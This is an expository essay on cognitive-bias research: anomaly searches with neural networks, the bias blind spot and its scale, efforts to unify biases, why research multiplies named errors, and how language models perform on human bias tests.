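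A neural network trained on such data can predict choices well, but its thousands of internal numbers don't explain those choices. Mullainathan and Rambachan wanted something an economist could read. They trained a small network on 8,831 of the problems and tested it on another 1,000, where it predicted choices clearly better than expected utility theory did. They then searched its predictions for anomalies in two ways.

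In one method, a program proposes a few choice problems and records what the network predicts people will choose. A second program searches for utilities that would make all those choices consistent. The first program keeps adjusting its problems to make such utilities harder to find, and if none fit, it has found an anomaly. The other method starts from a random problem and alters the probabilities in ways that should make no difference under expected utility theory, until the network's prediction changes.

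For gambles with two possible payments, the search produced 881 anomalies. In 753 of them, the network predicted that people would choose the plainly worse option, as the online workers had often done. Another 36 belonged to a family that includes the common ratio effect, so the program had rediscovered a classic anomaly from data alone. The remaining 92 were of two kinds that Mullainathan and Rambachan had not seen in the literature.

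One example of the new kinds comes from a trial run that used a simulated person with prospect-theory weights in place of the network.

| Problem | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22% chance of $6.71, 78% chance of $8.98 | **$7.17 for certain** |
| B | **49% chance of $6.71, 51% chance of $8.98** | 45% chance of $7.17, 55% chance of $8.04 |

The simulated person makes the choices in bold. From problem A to problem B, option 1 gets worse because the lower payment becomes more likely, and option 2 gets better because it now pays at least $7.17 and often more. Yet the person switches from option 2 to option 1. This is stranger than the Allais pair, because someone could reject expected utility theory altogether and still agree that making one option better and the other worse is no reason to switch to the one that got worse. The weighting function can produce this switch because it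 gives full weight to certainty, and the improved option 2 is no longer certain to pay any particular amount.

To see whether real people do this, Mullainathan and Rambachan tested 60 of the anomalies generated from the network on about 1,000 new participants, with real money. On average, 8.5 per cent of participants showed the pattern in the table. The rate was 11.4 per cent for the family that includes the common ratio effect and 7.2 per cent for gambles with three possible payments. Mullainathan and Rambachan point out that these rates are similar to those for famous anomalies such as the Allais pair.

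That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the rates for famous anomalies also include a lot of noise. The researchers tested whether the new rates were above zero, and random mistakes alone could put them there. People who always preferred option 2 but pressed the wrong button one time in ten would show the pattern in the table 9 per cent of the time. The search certainly adds a list of precise problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Whether each one deserves a name depends on experiments that measure how often people change their answer when asked the same question twice.

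### What incoherent choices cost

In theory, people with inconsistent preferences can lose all their money. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple should pay a little for each swap and keep trading in a circle until the money runs out. Economists call such a person a money pump. In 2016 Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for evidence that this or any other kind of incoherence harms people in practice.

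They found little evidence that incoherence harms people. As Gigerenzer summarises the review, over 100 studies had examined circular preferences, and none had shown that anybody could become a money pump. More than 1,000 had found preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. These reversals largely disappeared when experimenters exploited them for profit or gave people financial feedback. Hundreds of studies of framing offered little sign that it leaves people worse off. The reviewers also found little to link incoherence with lower income, worse health, less happiness or a shorter life.

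Gigerenzer admits that a lack of evidence that biases cause harm isn't evidence that they cause none. This matters because a typical framing experiment takes a few minutes and collects no data on participants' health or savings. With Oprea's mirrors, the loss from a mistake can be measured in dollars. Prospect theory predicts that people will value the matching lottery at roughly $17, and a person who accepts that amount for a mirror worth $22.50 loses $5.50. But few choices outside a laboratory resemble putting a value on a hundred boxes of money.

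In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff gave adults a set of decision tests, including tests of framing, sunk costs and overconfidence, and asked about bad outcomes that poor decisions can cause, from missing a flight to going bankrupt. People with better combined scores reported fewer of these outcomes, even after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability. The combined score doesn't show which biases led to the outcomes, or whether any single one did.

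A Dutch study challenges Arkes and his colleagues more directly, because it measured only coherence. In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and colleagues had members of a large household panel make a series of choices about risky investments, and scored how close each person came to maximising some utility, whatever it might be. People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, and differences in income and education didn't explain the gap. Consistency may help people build up savings, or people with savings may become more consistent because they get more practice at dividing money between investments.

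## The bias blind spot and why new names keep appearing

The bias blind spot is people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. Psychologists named it only in 2002, so we can easily trace its development from the first experiments to a standard questionnaire and ask whether the name refers to anything new.

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students a booklet that described eight biases, calling each one an "effect" or a "tendency". These included the halo effect and the self-serving bias, which is taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how much they and the average American showed each tendency, on a scale from 1 to 9. On average, they gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

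Stanford students may be less biased than the average American, so this result doesn't prove they were mistaken. In a second survey, 30 students compared themselves with the average student in their class. If everyone had judged both accurately, the two averages would have been equal. The students rated themselves 5.05 on average and their classmates 5.85, although the difference was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases.

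A change of wording may have helped shrink the gap from 1.44 points to 0.80. Descriptions in the first survey began by saying that psychologists had claimed that "people" show the tendency. In the second, the researchers changed this to "some people" so that participants would feel less obliged to rate others as highly biased. The comparison group also changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the wording.

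The students did rate themselves as slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (expecting to finish a task sooner than one does), though that difference could have been chance. Pronin and colleagues think this is because people notice these failings, even if only after a deadline has passed. By contrast, nothing in the experience of judging an attractive person reveals a halo effect.

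To test this, they surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco airport about a wider set of biases. Six psychology students had rated how easily people notice each bias in themselves and how badly it reflects on them. The travellers claimed to be less prone than other travellers to the biases that are hard to notice, but not to the others. However, most of the hard-to-notice biases were also embarrassing. Embarrassment predicted the travellers' claims at least as well (a correlation of 0.70, against 0.42 for being hard to notice), so vanity could also explain the result. Pronin and colleagues suspect that the two work together, because people who notice a failing and can't get rid of it come to regard it as common and forgivable.

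### Denial after an explanation

In another study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. They then read about the better-than-average effect, including the claim that 70 to 80 per cent of people show it. When asked how objective measures would rate them, only 19 of the 79 said less favourably than they had rated themselves. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

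Many of the 60 students who stood by their ratings may have been right rather than stubborn. About half of the 91 students, or 46, could have been better than the typical student. Even if all 46 were among the 60, at least 14 were wrong. That is good evidence that explaining a bias doesn't cure everyone of it, but much weaker evidence about any particular student.

The last study put students in pairs. Each took a sham test of "social intelligence". The experimenter then told one student, chosen at random, that they had scored at the 80th percentile, and told the other that they had scored at the 30th. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score considered the test more valid. These students then rated, from 1 to 7, how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. They gave their partners 4.30 and themselves 3.57.

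Nearly all of this difference came from the winners, who rated themselves 3.67 and the losers 5.00. The losers rated themselves 3.40 and the winners 3.60. With only 15 people on each side, the result is hard to interpret, but people may simply recognise sour grapes more easily than satisfaction.

### How the finding became a scale

Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) turned the finding into a personality measure in *Bias Blind Spot*. They wrote 27 descriptions of biases and kept the 14 that worked best together. People rate themselves and the average American on each bias, and their score is the average difference between the two ratings. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.80 between two tests eight days apart. In a later study of 661 people, 85 per cent showed the blind spot and only one person clearly showed the opposite. An online inventory of bias measures now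 has an entry called *Bias blind spot*, with a one-line definition, the 14 items and the scoring rule.

Scopelliti and colleagues call the blind spot a "metabias", a bias in recognising other biases, and argue that it is distinct from intelligence, self-esteem and general decision-making skill. Among 100 people who also took separate decision tests, such as resistance to framing and overconfidence, they report correlations mostly below 0.1 between those tests and the blind spot scale. People who scored higher on the scale gave less weight to advice and benefited less from training against another bias. They were also more likely to rate themselves above average at easy tasks and below average at hard ones, which wouldn't happen if the scale only measured a high opinion of oneself.

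The 14 items have an average correlation of about 0.30, which Scopelliti and colleagues take as a sign of a single underlying trait. But every item consists of the same two questions on the same scale, so someone who habitually rates the average American a 6 and themselves a 4 will look consistent whatever the reason for the habit.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) suspected in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* that the questionnaire produces part of the effect. Participants read that people show a certain tendency, then rate how strongly the average respondent shows it. If they answered "not at all", they would contradict what the experimenter had just told them. The description doesn't imply anything about a particular reader, so participants can rate themselves high or low without contradicting it.

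In two experiments with 1,057 people, the blind spot appeared again at a moderate size (*d* = 0.45 and 0.40). As Mandel and colleagues had predicted, ratings of others varied less than ratings of oneself, and more of them were above the middle of the scale (74 per cent against 50 in the first experiment). These results fit the explanation but are only a weak test of it. People's ratings of themselves would vary more anyway, because each person is describing someone different. And if ratings of others are higher on average, more of them will usually be above the middle. A better test would change only the description, which Pronin and colleagues almost did by accident.

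The experiments also counted against the usual explanation, which is that people look inward to detect their own bias but look at behaviour to detect other people's. Participants reported looking inward about equally in both cases, and relied more on how people generally behave even when judging themselves.

Mandel and colleagues checked whether people who claim to be less biased than others are right by testing 404 people for six of the biases they had rated. For five of the six, the size of someone's blind spot had no clear connection with how biased that person was. For the sixth, the halo effect, people with a larger blind spot were slightly less biased. People therefore seem to know very little about how biased they are compared with others, and on average they guess in their own favor. This makes the blind spot look like a case of the better-than-average effect, an interpretation that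 Pronin and colleagues accepted as possible in 2002.

### Seventeen biases from six beliefs

Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, propose that the blind spot and 16 other biases all come from the same process. Each needs only a basic belief and a preference for information that fits what one already believes, usually called confirmation bias. People look for evidence that agrees with them, remember it better and find more faults in evidence that doesn't.

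| Basic belief | Biases that may follow from it |
|---|---|
| My experience is a reasonable reference | Spotlight effect (overestimating how much others notice one), illusion of transparency, illusory transparency of intention, false consensus effect, social projection |
| I make correct assessments of the world | Bias blind spot, hostile media bias |
| I am good | Better-than-average effect, self-serving bias |
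| My group is a reasonable reference | Ethnocentric bias, in-group projection |
| My group is good | In-group bias, ultimate attribution error, linguistic intergroup bias, intergroup sensitivity effect |
| People's attributes, not their circumstances, shape outcomes | Fundamental attribution error, outcome bias |

Pronin's sham test can illustrate two of these. A student who believes "I am good" hears that she scored at the 80th percentile. The result fits her belief, so she has no reason to look for faults in the test and calls it valid. Her partner shares her belief about himself but scored badly, so he can keep it only by doubting the test. He looks for faults and finds some. Their answers show the self-serving bias.

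The experimenter then asks the winner whether her score influenced her opinion of the test. She also believes "I make correct assessments", and she remembers a sensible test and no temptation to flatter herself, so she says that her score had little influence. Her partner called the same test invalid. If her own assessment is correct, something must have distorted his, and she thinks it was most likely his low score. This tendency to see bias in other people's judgments but not in one's own is called the bias blind spot.

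The third derivation uses the same belief. Suppose a television report gives equal time to both sides of a political dispute. A viewer who is sure that her side is right thinks an accurate report would have favoured it, so a balanced one seems slanted against her. A viewer on the other side reasons the same way, and both complain about the same programme. Psychologists call this the hostile media bias. It differs from the blind spot mainly in that researchers ask people to judge a news report instead of another person.

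Oeberst and Imhoff claim that a belief and confirmation bias would be enough to predict that each of the 17 biases exists, without denying that other causes contribute. This does simplify the list, but that is easy to do if a theorist can choose the beliefs after seeing the biases. The belief "I am good" is close to a description of the better-than-average effect. It also predicts too much, since it gives people a reason to deny that they procrastinate, and they don't deny it.

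Pronin's losers pose a similar problem for the derivation of the blind spot. If it were correct, they would have accused the winners of bias as readily as the winners accused them, but they hardly did. A stronger test would vary the belief. For example, someone convinced he is hopeless at mathematics should distrust a good mark. If he welcomes it, the belief isn't causing the bias.

Even if all 17 derivations are right, they cover only a small part of the list. Anchoring, base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy aren't among the 17. It is hard to think of a flattering belief that would explain the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

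### Two theories that may be one

In the same year, Dan Simon and Stephen Read independently published another theory meant to explain many biases at once, which they call coherence-based reasoning. They argue that people interpret everything they are considering so that it fits together as well as possible, and that this can distort their judgement, especially when they start with a strong belief, emotion or goal. They use the theory to explain the halo effect, in-group bias, outcome bias and confirmation bias itself.

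The theories differ mainly in the direction of influence between beliefs and evidence. Suppose a detective suspects the gardener, but a witness reports seeing the gardener in another town. The detective can reconcile the two by doubting the witness, dropping the suspicion, or doing a little of each. Oeberst and Imhoff's theory concentrates on the first option, in which the belief changes how the detective treats the evidence. Simon and Read's theory allows all three.

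Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025), in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, tried to join the two theories. Simon and Read had written that the theories could "coexist comfortably", but Oeberst and her colleagues found this unsatisfactory because it risked a jangle fallacy, treating one phenomenon as two because it has two names. They suggest that their own process may be a special case of Simon and Read's. Their process should occur when the prior belief is strong, or when neither other beliefs nor clear evidence seriously oppose a new belief.

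People can interpret evidence in a biased way even when they have little commitment to a side. In one experiment cited by Oeberst and colleagues, participants took the role of prosecutor or defence counsel and read the same mixed evidence. They interpreted it in favour of their assigned side and played down whatever conflicted with it. Oeberst and colleagues expect the effect to disappear if the evidence is strong and all favours the other side.

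Oeberst and colleagues also describe a result that doesn't fit their prediction well. Researchers showed people what were supposedly their own answers to political questions, but had reversed some of them. Participants then justified opinions they had never expressed, although their real opinions should have prevented this. Oeberst and colleagues suggest that people may have been trying not to look inattentive, which is possible, but they admit their prediction needs a proper test.

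Without such predictions, coherence explains too much, since it can account for the detective either keeping the suspicion or dropping it. The proposal that stronger beliefs change less is therefore useful, if researchers can agree on what "strong" means. Some have measured how extreme a belief is, and others how confident people are in it or how committed they are to it. A review of the research found that these don't all have the same effect.

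### Whether biases go together

If biases have a common cause, one might expect people who show one of them strongly to show the others strongly too. In 2015 Predrag Teovanović, Goran Knežević and Lazar Stankov tested 243 students on seven biases, among them anchoring, base-rate neglect, outcome bias and sunk costs. The correlations between the biases were all below 0.20. Unreliable tests can make a correlation look too small, but all except the test of hindsight bias had reliabilities above 0.70. Correcting for that would raise a correlation of 0.20 to at most

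$$\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.70}} \approx 0.29,$$

which means that knowing how biased someone is on one test would explain about 8 per cent of the differences on another.

This is strong evidence against the idea that some people are more biased than others in every way. It is weaker evidence against Oeberst and Imhoff's theory, because outcome bias is the only one of the seven that they try to explain. A shared process also needn't produce correlations between biases. If everyone believed "I make correct assessments" about equally strongly, the belief could cause several biases without making some people more prone to all of them.

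Other researchers have found more agreement between tests. Scopelliti and colleagues cite several studies in which people perform fairly consistently across decision tasks, and the set of decision tests that predicted bad outcomes such as bankruptcy combines its results into one score. The amount of agreement may depend largely on which tasks are included. In Mandel's second experiment, people with higher cognitive ability were less prone to anchoring, outcome bias and belief bias (accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable). Ability made no clear difference to the conjunction fallacy, the halo effect or the self-serving bias. Scores for the first three biases would probably agree more than scores for all six, because the first three are all related to ability.

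So the biases on the list probably fall into several families, rather than all having one cause or each having its own. Nobody has yet given a large group of people reliable tests of all 17 biases in Oeberst and Imhoff's table. Such a study would show whether people who show one bias also tend to show the others that supposedly stem from the same belief.

### Why research produces names for errors

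Many biases overlap, but researchers keep naming them separately. Krueger and Funder blame this on the way social psychologists choose, analyse and publish experiments.

One of their examples comes from the research behind the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character rather than their situation. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked students to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and judge what the writers really thought. When the writers had chosen their side, the students saw a difference of 42.2 points between the attitudes of the two groups of writers. When the writers had been told which side to take, the difference was 21.2 points. The students had allowed for the situation and cut their estimate in half, but the effect takes its name from the half that remained. (Some psychologists call it the correspondence bias, but, as Krueger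 and Funder observe, the more evocative name won.)

Statistical tests make this worse. Suppose that people's estimates are too high by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 20. An experiment with 25 people has a standard error of 4 points and will probably find no significant bias, but the sample is too small to rule one out. With 10,000 people the standard error is 0.2, and the same trivial error becomes a highly significant bias. In both cases, the researcher can't conclude that people judge well. Krueger and Funder recommend reporting the size of errors and using Bayesian methods, which can show that the data favour accuracy over a particular alternative.

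Surprising results also get more attention. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, the best known on obedience, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they thought were painful electric shocks. Krueger and Funder point out that across 18 versions, the share who obeyed fully ranged from none to 93 per cent and averaged 37.5 per cent. In the two versions that people usually hear about, the shares were 63 and 48 per cent. Obedience isn't a cognitive bias, but the same selection can affect research on biases. If a researcher tries several wordings of a problem and one produces a large error, others will repeat that one and soon forget the wordings that people handled well.

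### Opposite errors

This way of working also produces biases that contradict each other. Krueger and Funder's table of errors includes several such pairs.

| One error | Its opposite |
|---|---|
| False consensus effect: overestimating how many people share one's views or habits | False uniqueness effect: underestimating it |
| Optimistic bias | Pessimistic bias |
| Positivity bias: judging people too favourably | Negativity bias: giving too much weight to their bad points |
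| Hot hand fallacy: expecting a streak to continue | Gambler's fallacy: expecting it to end |

Two opposite biases can both be real. People may expect a basketball player's streak to continue and a coin's streak to end, and they may think they are above average at driving and below average at juggling. But a pair of opposite biases is useful only with a rule for when each applies. Without one, an error in either direction will confirm that people are biased, because there is one name for estimates that are too high and another for those that are too low.

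A named bias sometimes isn't an error at all, and the false consensus effect is an example. Suppose somebody likes a new film and has no idea how many others do. If every proportion from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely beforehand, one favourable opinion, even their own, should raise their estimate to two-thirds. By the same rule, somebody who dislikes the film should guess that a third of people like it. A psychologist who applied the usual test for false consensus would find that each group overestimates the popularity of its own view, although everyone has used the evidence correctly. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this kind of argument around 1990 and wrote of the effect's "potential nonfalsity".

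Real people usually know some opinions besides their own, so they have less reason to rely on their own when estimating what others think. In 2000 Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel reported that the false consensus effect disappeared when they gave people representative information about others and paid them for accuracy. The second Many Labs project replicated the effect, but this doesn't settle whether it is an error, because the project used the usual comparison between groups, which can't distinguish a sensible inference from a mistake.

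Names can also sound like opposites and mean nearly the same thing. The blind-spot questionnaire has separate items for confirmation bias and "disconfirmation bias". The first describes people who argue against bad news about their favourite politician, and the second describes people who are more critical of evidence that a habit is dangerous if they have the habit themselves. Both involve finding fault with unwelcome evidence. Oeberst and Imhoff list further names for parts of this process, including congeniality bias, biased assimilation, evaluation bias, motivated scepticism and belief perseverance. Some of these refer to different stages, such as choosing what to read and deciding what to believe, so they aren't pure duplicates, but counting them as separate flaws would still mean counting one tendency several times.

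### Citations and the "bias bias"

The best-known evidence that researchers prefer findings of error is Christensen-Szalanski and Beach's 1984 citation study. Articles that found poor reasoning were cited about 28 times on average, and articles that found good reasoning about 5 times. The journals had published both kinds in fairly similar numbers, so anyone who learned about the field from its most cited articles would have got a distorted picture of it.

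An average like this can depend heavily on a few famous articles. If 49 out of 50 articles on errors had 5 citations each and the last had 1,155, the average would be 28, but the typical article would have no advantage. Tversky and Kahneman's early work was famous enough that it could have raised the average this way, and researchers may have cited it for its theory rather than its pessimism. In 1993 Richard Robins and Kenneth Craik disputed that the field had a citation bias at all. The raw difference was clearly large, but we can't tell from it why people cited what they did.

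Krueger and Funder are mostly concerned with what researchers choose to study and report. Gigerenzer (2018) thinks that researchers also misread their results, a problem he calls the "bias bias". In his account, behavioural economists wanted to bring psychology into the theory of rational choice but ended up portraying psychology as the source of irrationality. When people departed from the theory, economists blamed the mind rather than the theory. He returned to the subject in a 2025 article, *Two kinds of bias*.

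Gigerenzer's charge fits some famous cases, such as the 1985 basketball study and much of the Dunning–Kruger effect. But a few cases don't establish a systematic bias among researchers. By Gigerenzer's own definition, researchers would have to see biases that aren't there more often than they miss real ones, and nobody has counted both. The blind spot survives his objection better than most biases because noise in individual ratings can't explain why 85 per cent of people lean the same way, though the wording of the questions might.

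### The case for many names

Kruger and Savitsky (2004), in *The "reign of error" in social psychology*, replied that the harms Krueger and Funder blamed on the focus on errors were "more imagined than real". Other commentators went further and argued, as Krueger and Funder (2004) summarise it in *Social psychology*, that studying failures is the most efficient way to understand how people think. Kahneman and Tversky had made a similar argument in 1982. Krueger and Funder answered that they wanted psychology to cover good judgement as well as bad, not to be cheerful.

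The defenders are right that errors can be informative. If people judged everything perfectly, an experimenter could learn what they conclude but not how they get there. That is a reason to study errors, but giving each one its own name needs a separate justification.

The best reason to keep separate names for biases is that two biases with the same cause may need different remedies. A hospital that wants to avoid outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) can have reviewers assess a doctor's decision before they learn what happened to the patient. This wouldn't reduce the fundamental attribution error (giving too much weight to a person's character and too little to their situation), although Oeberst and Imhoff trace both biases to the same belief. To reduce that error, the hospital would have to tell the reviewers more about the doctor's situation, such as how many other patients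 were waiting. The hospital wouldn't learn to take either step from a warning about "confirmation bias".

It is much less certain that learning the names helps people catch their own mistakes. Most of Pronin's students showed the better-than-average effect, and three-quarters of those who did stood by their ratings after reading a clear description of it moments later. People seem willing to apply such descriptions to somebody else, as the winners did to the losers. The names may therefore be more useful when colleagues check each other's judgement than when people check their own.

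## Human bias tests given to language models

Researchers now give many of these tests to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. The tests need little adapting because most have been written questions since 1974. A model's answers are harder to interpret than a person's because its training text may include the question, the correct solution and fifty years of debate about both.

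### From questionnaire to prompt

A researcher first turns the question into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and usually adds a strict answer format so that a computer can score the response. In one prompt from *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), the last of 150 coin tosses was a head, and the model must give the probability that the next will be a tail, along with a confidence rating and a short explanation. The paper labels this a test of the conjunction fallacy, but the prompt tests the gambler's fallacy. Other researchers use multiple-choice questions. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) has scenarios for nine biases, and each scenario has three possible answers that differ in how biased they are.

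Most tests need two versions of the question, one with the misleading feature and one without. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores the difference as

$$s = k \cdot \frac{m_T - m_C}{n - 1},$$

where $m_T$ and $m_C$ are the average answers with and without the feature and $n$ is the number of options. The factor $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction that people shift. If an anchor moves the average answer from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-option scale, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. A negative score means that the model moved the opposite way, which a test that looks only for the human error would miss.

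Researchers usually replace human participants with repeated runs, giving a model the same prompt many times in separate conversations. The answers can vary because the model picks its words partly at random, to a degree that researchers can set. But a hundred runs are much less varied than a hundred people. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 36 to 42 per cent of people endorsed the Bayesian judgement about a person for each of three professions. OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed it in 44 per cent of runs about a construction worker, 4 per cent of runs about a butcher and none about a firefighter. More runs would make those percentages more precise but wouldn't show how the model would answer about a fourth profession. The number of different questions therefore matters more than the number of runs. Kraishan collected 12,350 answers from seven models but used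 only five questions for each bias, so he rightly treats each bias as having five observations.

### Contamination

The first results are now dated. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, made several of the errors people make, including the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem. In the same year Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues tested a series of OpenAI's models on short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. The intuitive errors appeared as the models grew larger, then mostly disappeared in ChatGPT.

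Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) repeated classic tests on the latest models in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* and no longer saw the errors that earlier studies had reported. They then wrote harder tests for models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, from eight companies. The models averaged 96 per cent on 50 textbook probability exercises but 59 per cent on 20 counterintuitive problems, where the best model scored 84 per cent. The models solved most of the famous paradoxes almost perfectly, but their scores fell by over 20 per cent on average when the researchers disguised the same problems with a new story.

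One likely reason is contamination, the presence of a test question or its published answer in the text a model was trained on. The Linda problem appears in many textbooks and articles, usually followed by an explanation of the conjunction rule, so a model can produce the right answer by continuing a familiar passage. Researchers usually address this by changing the wording or the numbers so that a memorized answer no longer fits. OpenAI's o1 answered incorrectly when the Linda problem was changed in this way.

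Avena and colleagues wrote a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, one of three doors hides a car. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another that he knows doesn't hide the car, and switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. In the new version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from an ordinary one. The host opens a door with a sheep behind it, and the sheep turns out to be the ordinary one.

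Suppose the contestant picks each prize 100 times in 300 such games. When the contestant picks the valuable sheep, the host must show the ordinary one, so this happens in all 100 games. When the contestant picks the car, the host shows the ordinary sheep in about 50. When the contestant picks the ordinary sheep, the host must show the valuable one. Those 100 games are ruled out because the host showed the ordinary sheep here. Staying wins the valuable sheep in 100 of the remaining 150 games. Several models answered "switch", which is the right answer to the famous problem but not to this one.

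Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe AI built for fast decisions and that returns a choice with probabilities instead of text. They gave Jev a well-known conjunction problem 500 times, and it was right every time. On an adapted version, it was wrong all 500 times. Someone who had seen only the results on the original problem would have put its accuracy at 99 per cent or more.

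Results from a single rewrite can also be misleading. Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more versions and ran each 500 times. Jev was wrong in 54 per cent of the runs overall, but it was always right on eleven versions and always wrong on nine. Changing a problem may also make it harder for anybody. Avena and colleagues tested only models, so part of the drop on their disguised problems could come from the new stories being harder. Some of the stronger models also recognised the original problems, so the drop could understate the effect of memory.

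### Linda with one word changed

A better rewrite makes the familiar answer wrong. Keep the description of Linda, and ask which of these is more probable:

- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller or is active in the feminist movement.

Everyone who fits the first statement also fits the second, so the second can't be less probable. In the imagined group of 100 women like Linda, 5 are bank tellers and 4 of those are active feminists. If 60 of the 100 are active feminists, then 60 + 5 − 4 = 61 fit the second statement and only 5 fit the first.

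A model that answers "bank teller" has probably reproduced the solution to the original problem, or treated "or" as "and" because the problem usually uses "and". A model that rates the two statements equally likely would be right only if every active feminist in the group were a bank teller. It may have identified the problem as one about a group inside another without working out which group is which.

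The correct answer is less informative, because Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, so a model that judged by resemblance would also choose it. To distinguish correct reasoning from judgment by resemblance, a researcher needs a version with a new story in which resemblance favors the wrong answer. It might describe Karl, who spent years at sea and builds model ships, and ask whether he is more likely to be an accountant or an accountant who sails.

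| How the model answers | Original Linda | Linda with "or" | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rules of probability | Right | Right | Right |
| Recalls the published answer | Right | Wrong | Unpredictable |
| Always picks the shorter statement | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Judges by resemblance | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Jev got the original right and the adapted version wrong, which fits only the second row. A model that gets all three right has probably applied the rules, but the researcher should still reverse the order of the statements and try several more people like Karl.

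### New questions for the newest models

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used many newly written questions to test models from the second half of 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One question describes Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asks how likely it is that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimate was 2 per cent.

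These models made few of the classic errors. When Jhang asked about each statement in a separate conversation, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at its higher reasoning setting) rated conjunctions like the one about Tomasz as less likely, on average, than the unlikely half alone. People tend to rate the conjunction as more likely, and the models may have done so on particular questions despite the average. The base-rate problems were too easy to test for base-rate neglect, because the models' answers in a trial run were already very close to Bayes' rule.

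The anchoring questions had a different problem, because GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the true answer to too many of them. Anchoring experiments work on people because few of them know facts such as the height of Everest. A model that has the figure can give it without adjusting from an anchor, so a correct answer is little evidence of how the model would estimate something unknown. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had an anchoring index of about 0.95 for numbers that the prompt described as random, meaning that its estimates shifted almost as much as the anchors did.

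Other recent models also pass the conjunction test but fail a different one. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke the conjunction rule in English. But on questions where a larger dose should always move the estimate in the same direction, their estimates moved in the wrong direction about 30 per cent of the time.

Studies of framing disagree even about the direction of the effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six somewhat older models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, the disease problem and three similar stories, each in a gain version and a loss version. All six chose the safe option less often in the loss version, by 27 to 79 percentage points. The gap was 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment.

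Every model's gap shrank when the model could first read two cards with more details about the options. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's was 66, slightly more than with no cards. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so the gaps may have shrunk partly because the case for the safe option was stronger.

Kraishan found the reverse framing effect in seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their average framing score was −0.34, a shift of more than three steps on an 11-option scale in the direction opposite to people's. Anchoring had the human direction, with an average score of 0.16. His questions were about business decisions, whereas Chandramouli and Gernand's were about choosing between a safe option and a gamble, so both results could be right. Some of his answer scales also run in opposite directions in the two versions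 of a question, so the scores depend on reversing them correctly. The test is worth repeating with scales that run in the same direction.

### Errors learned from researchers

The source of a model's error is fairly clear in one case. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether models repeat a mistake that many scientists make about statistical significance. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Many researchers treat a result just below 0.05 as proof of an effect and one just above it as proof of none.

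In one question, 52 per cent of patients recovered on drug A and 44 per cent on drug B. The model was asked whether a new patient would be more likely to recover on A. For someone with no earlier information about the drugs, the probability that A is better is about $1 - p/2$, where $p$ is the p-value for the difference. That probability is 97.55 per cent if $p$ is 0.049 and 97.45 per cent if $p$ is 0.051, so the answer should hardly change.

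McShane and colleagues ran each version 100 times on each of 12 models from 2024 or earlier. According to Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), the models almost always chose drug A when the *p*-value was 0.049 and very rarely when it was 0.051. Caution doesn't reasonably explain this difference, because a reader who refused to choose at 0.051 would have almost the same reason to refuse at 0.049. Some models even mentioned significance when the question gave no *p*-value.

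People learn this threshold in statistics courses and repeat it in articles, which become training text for models. So a model can make the same error as people because it has learned from their writing, whatever caused the error in people.

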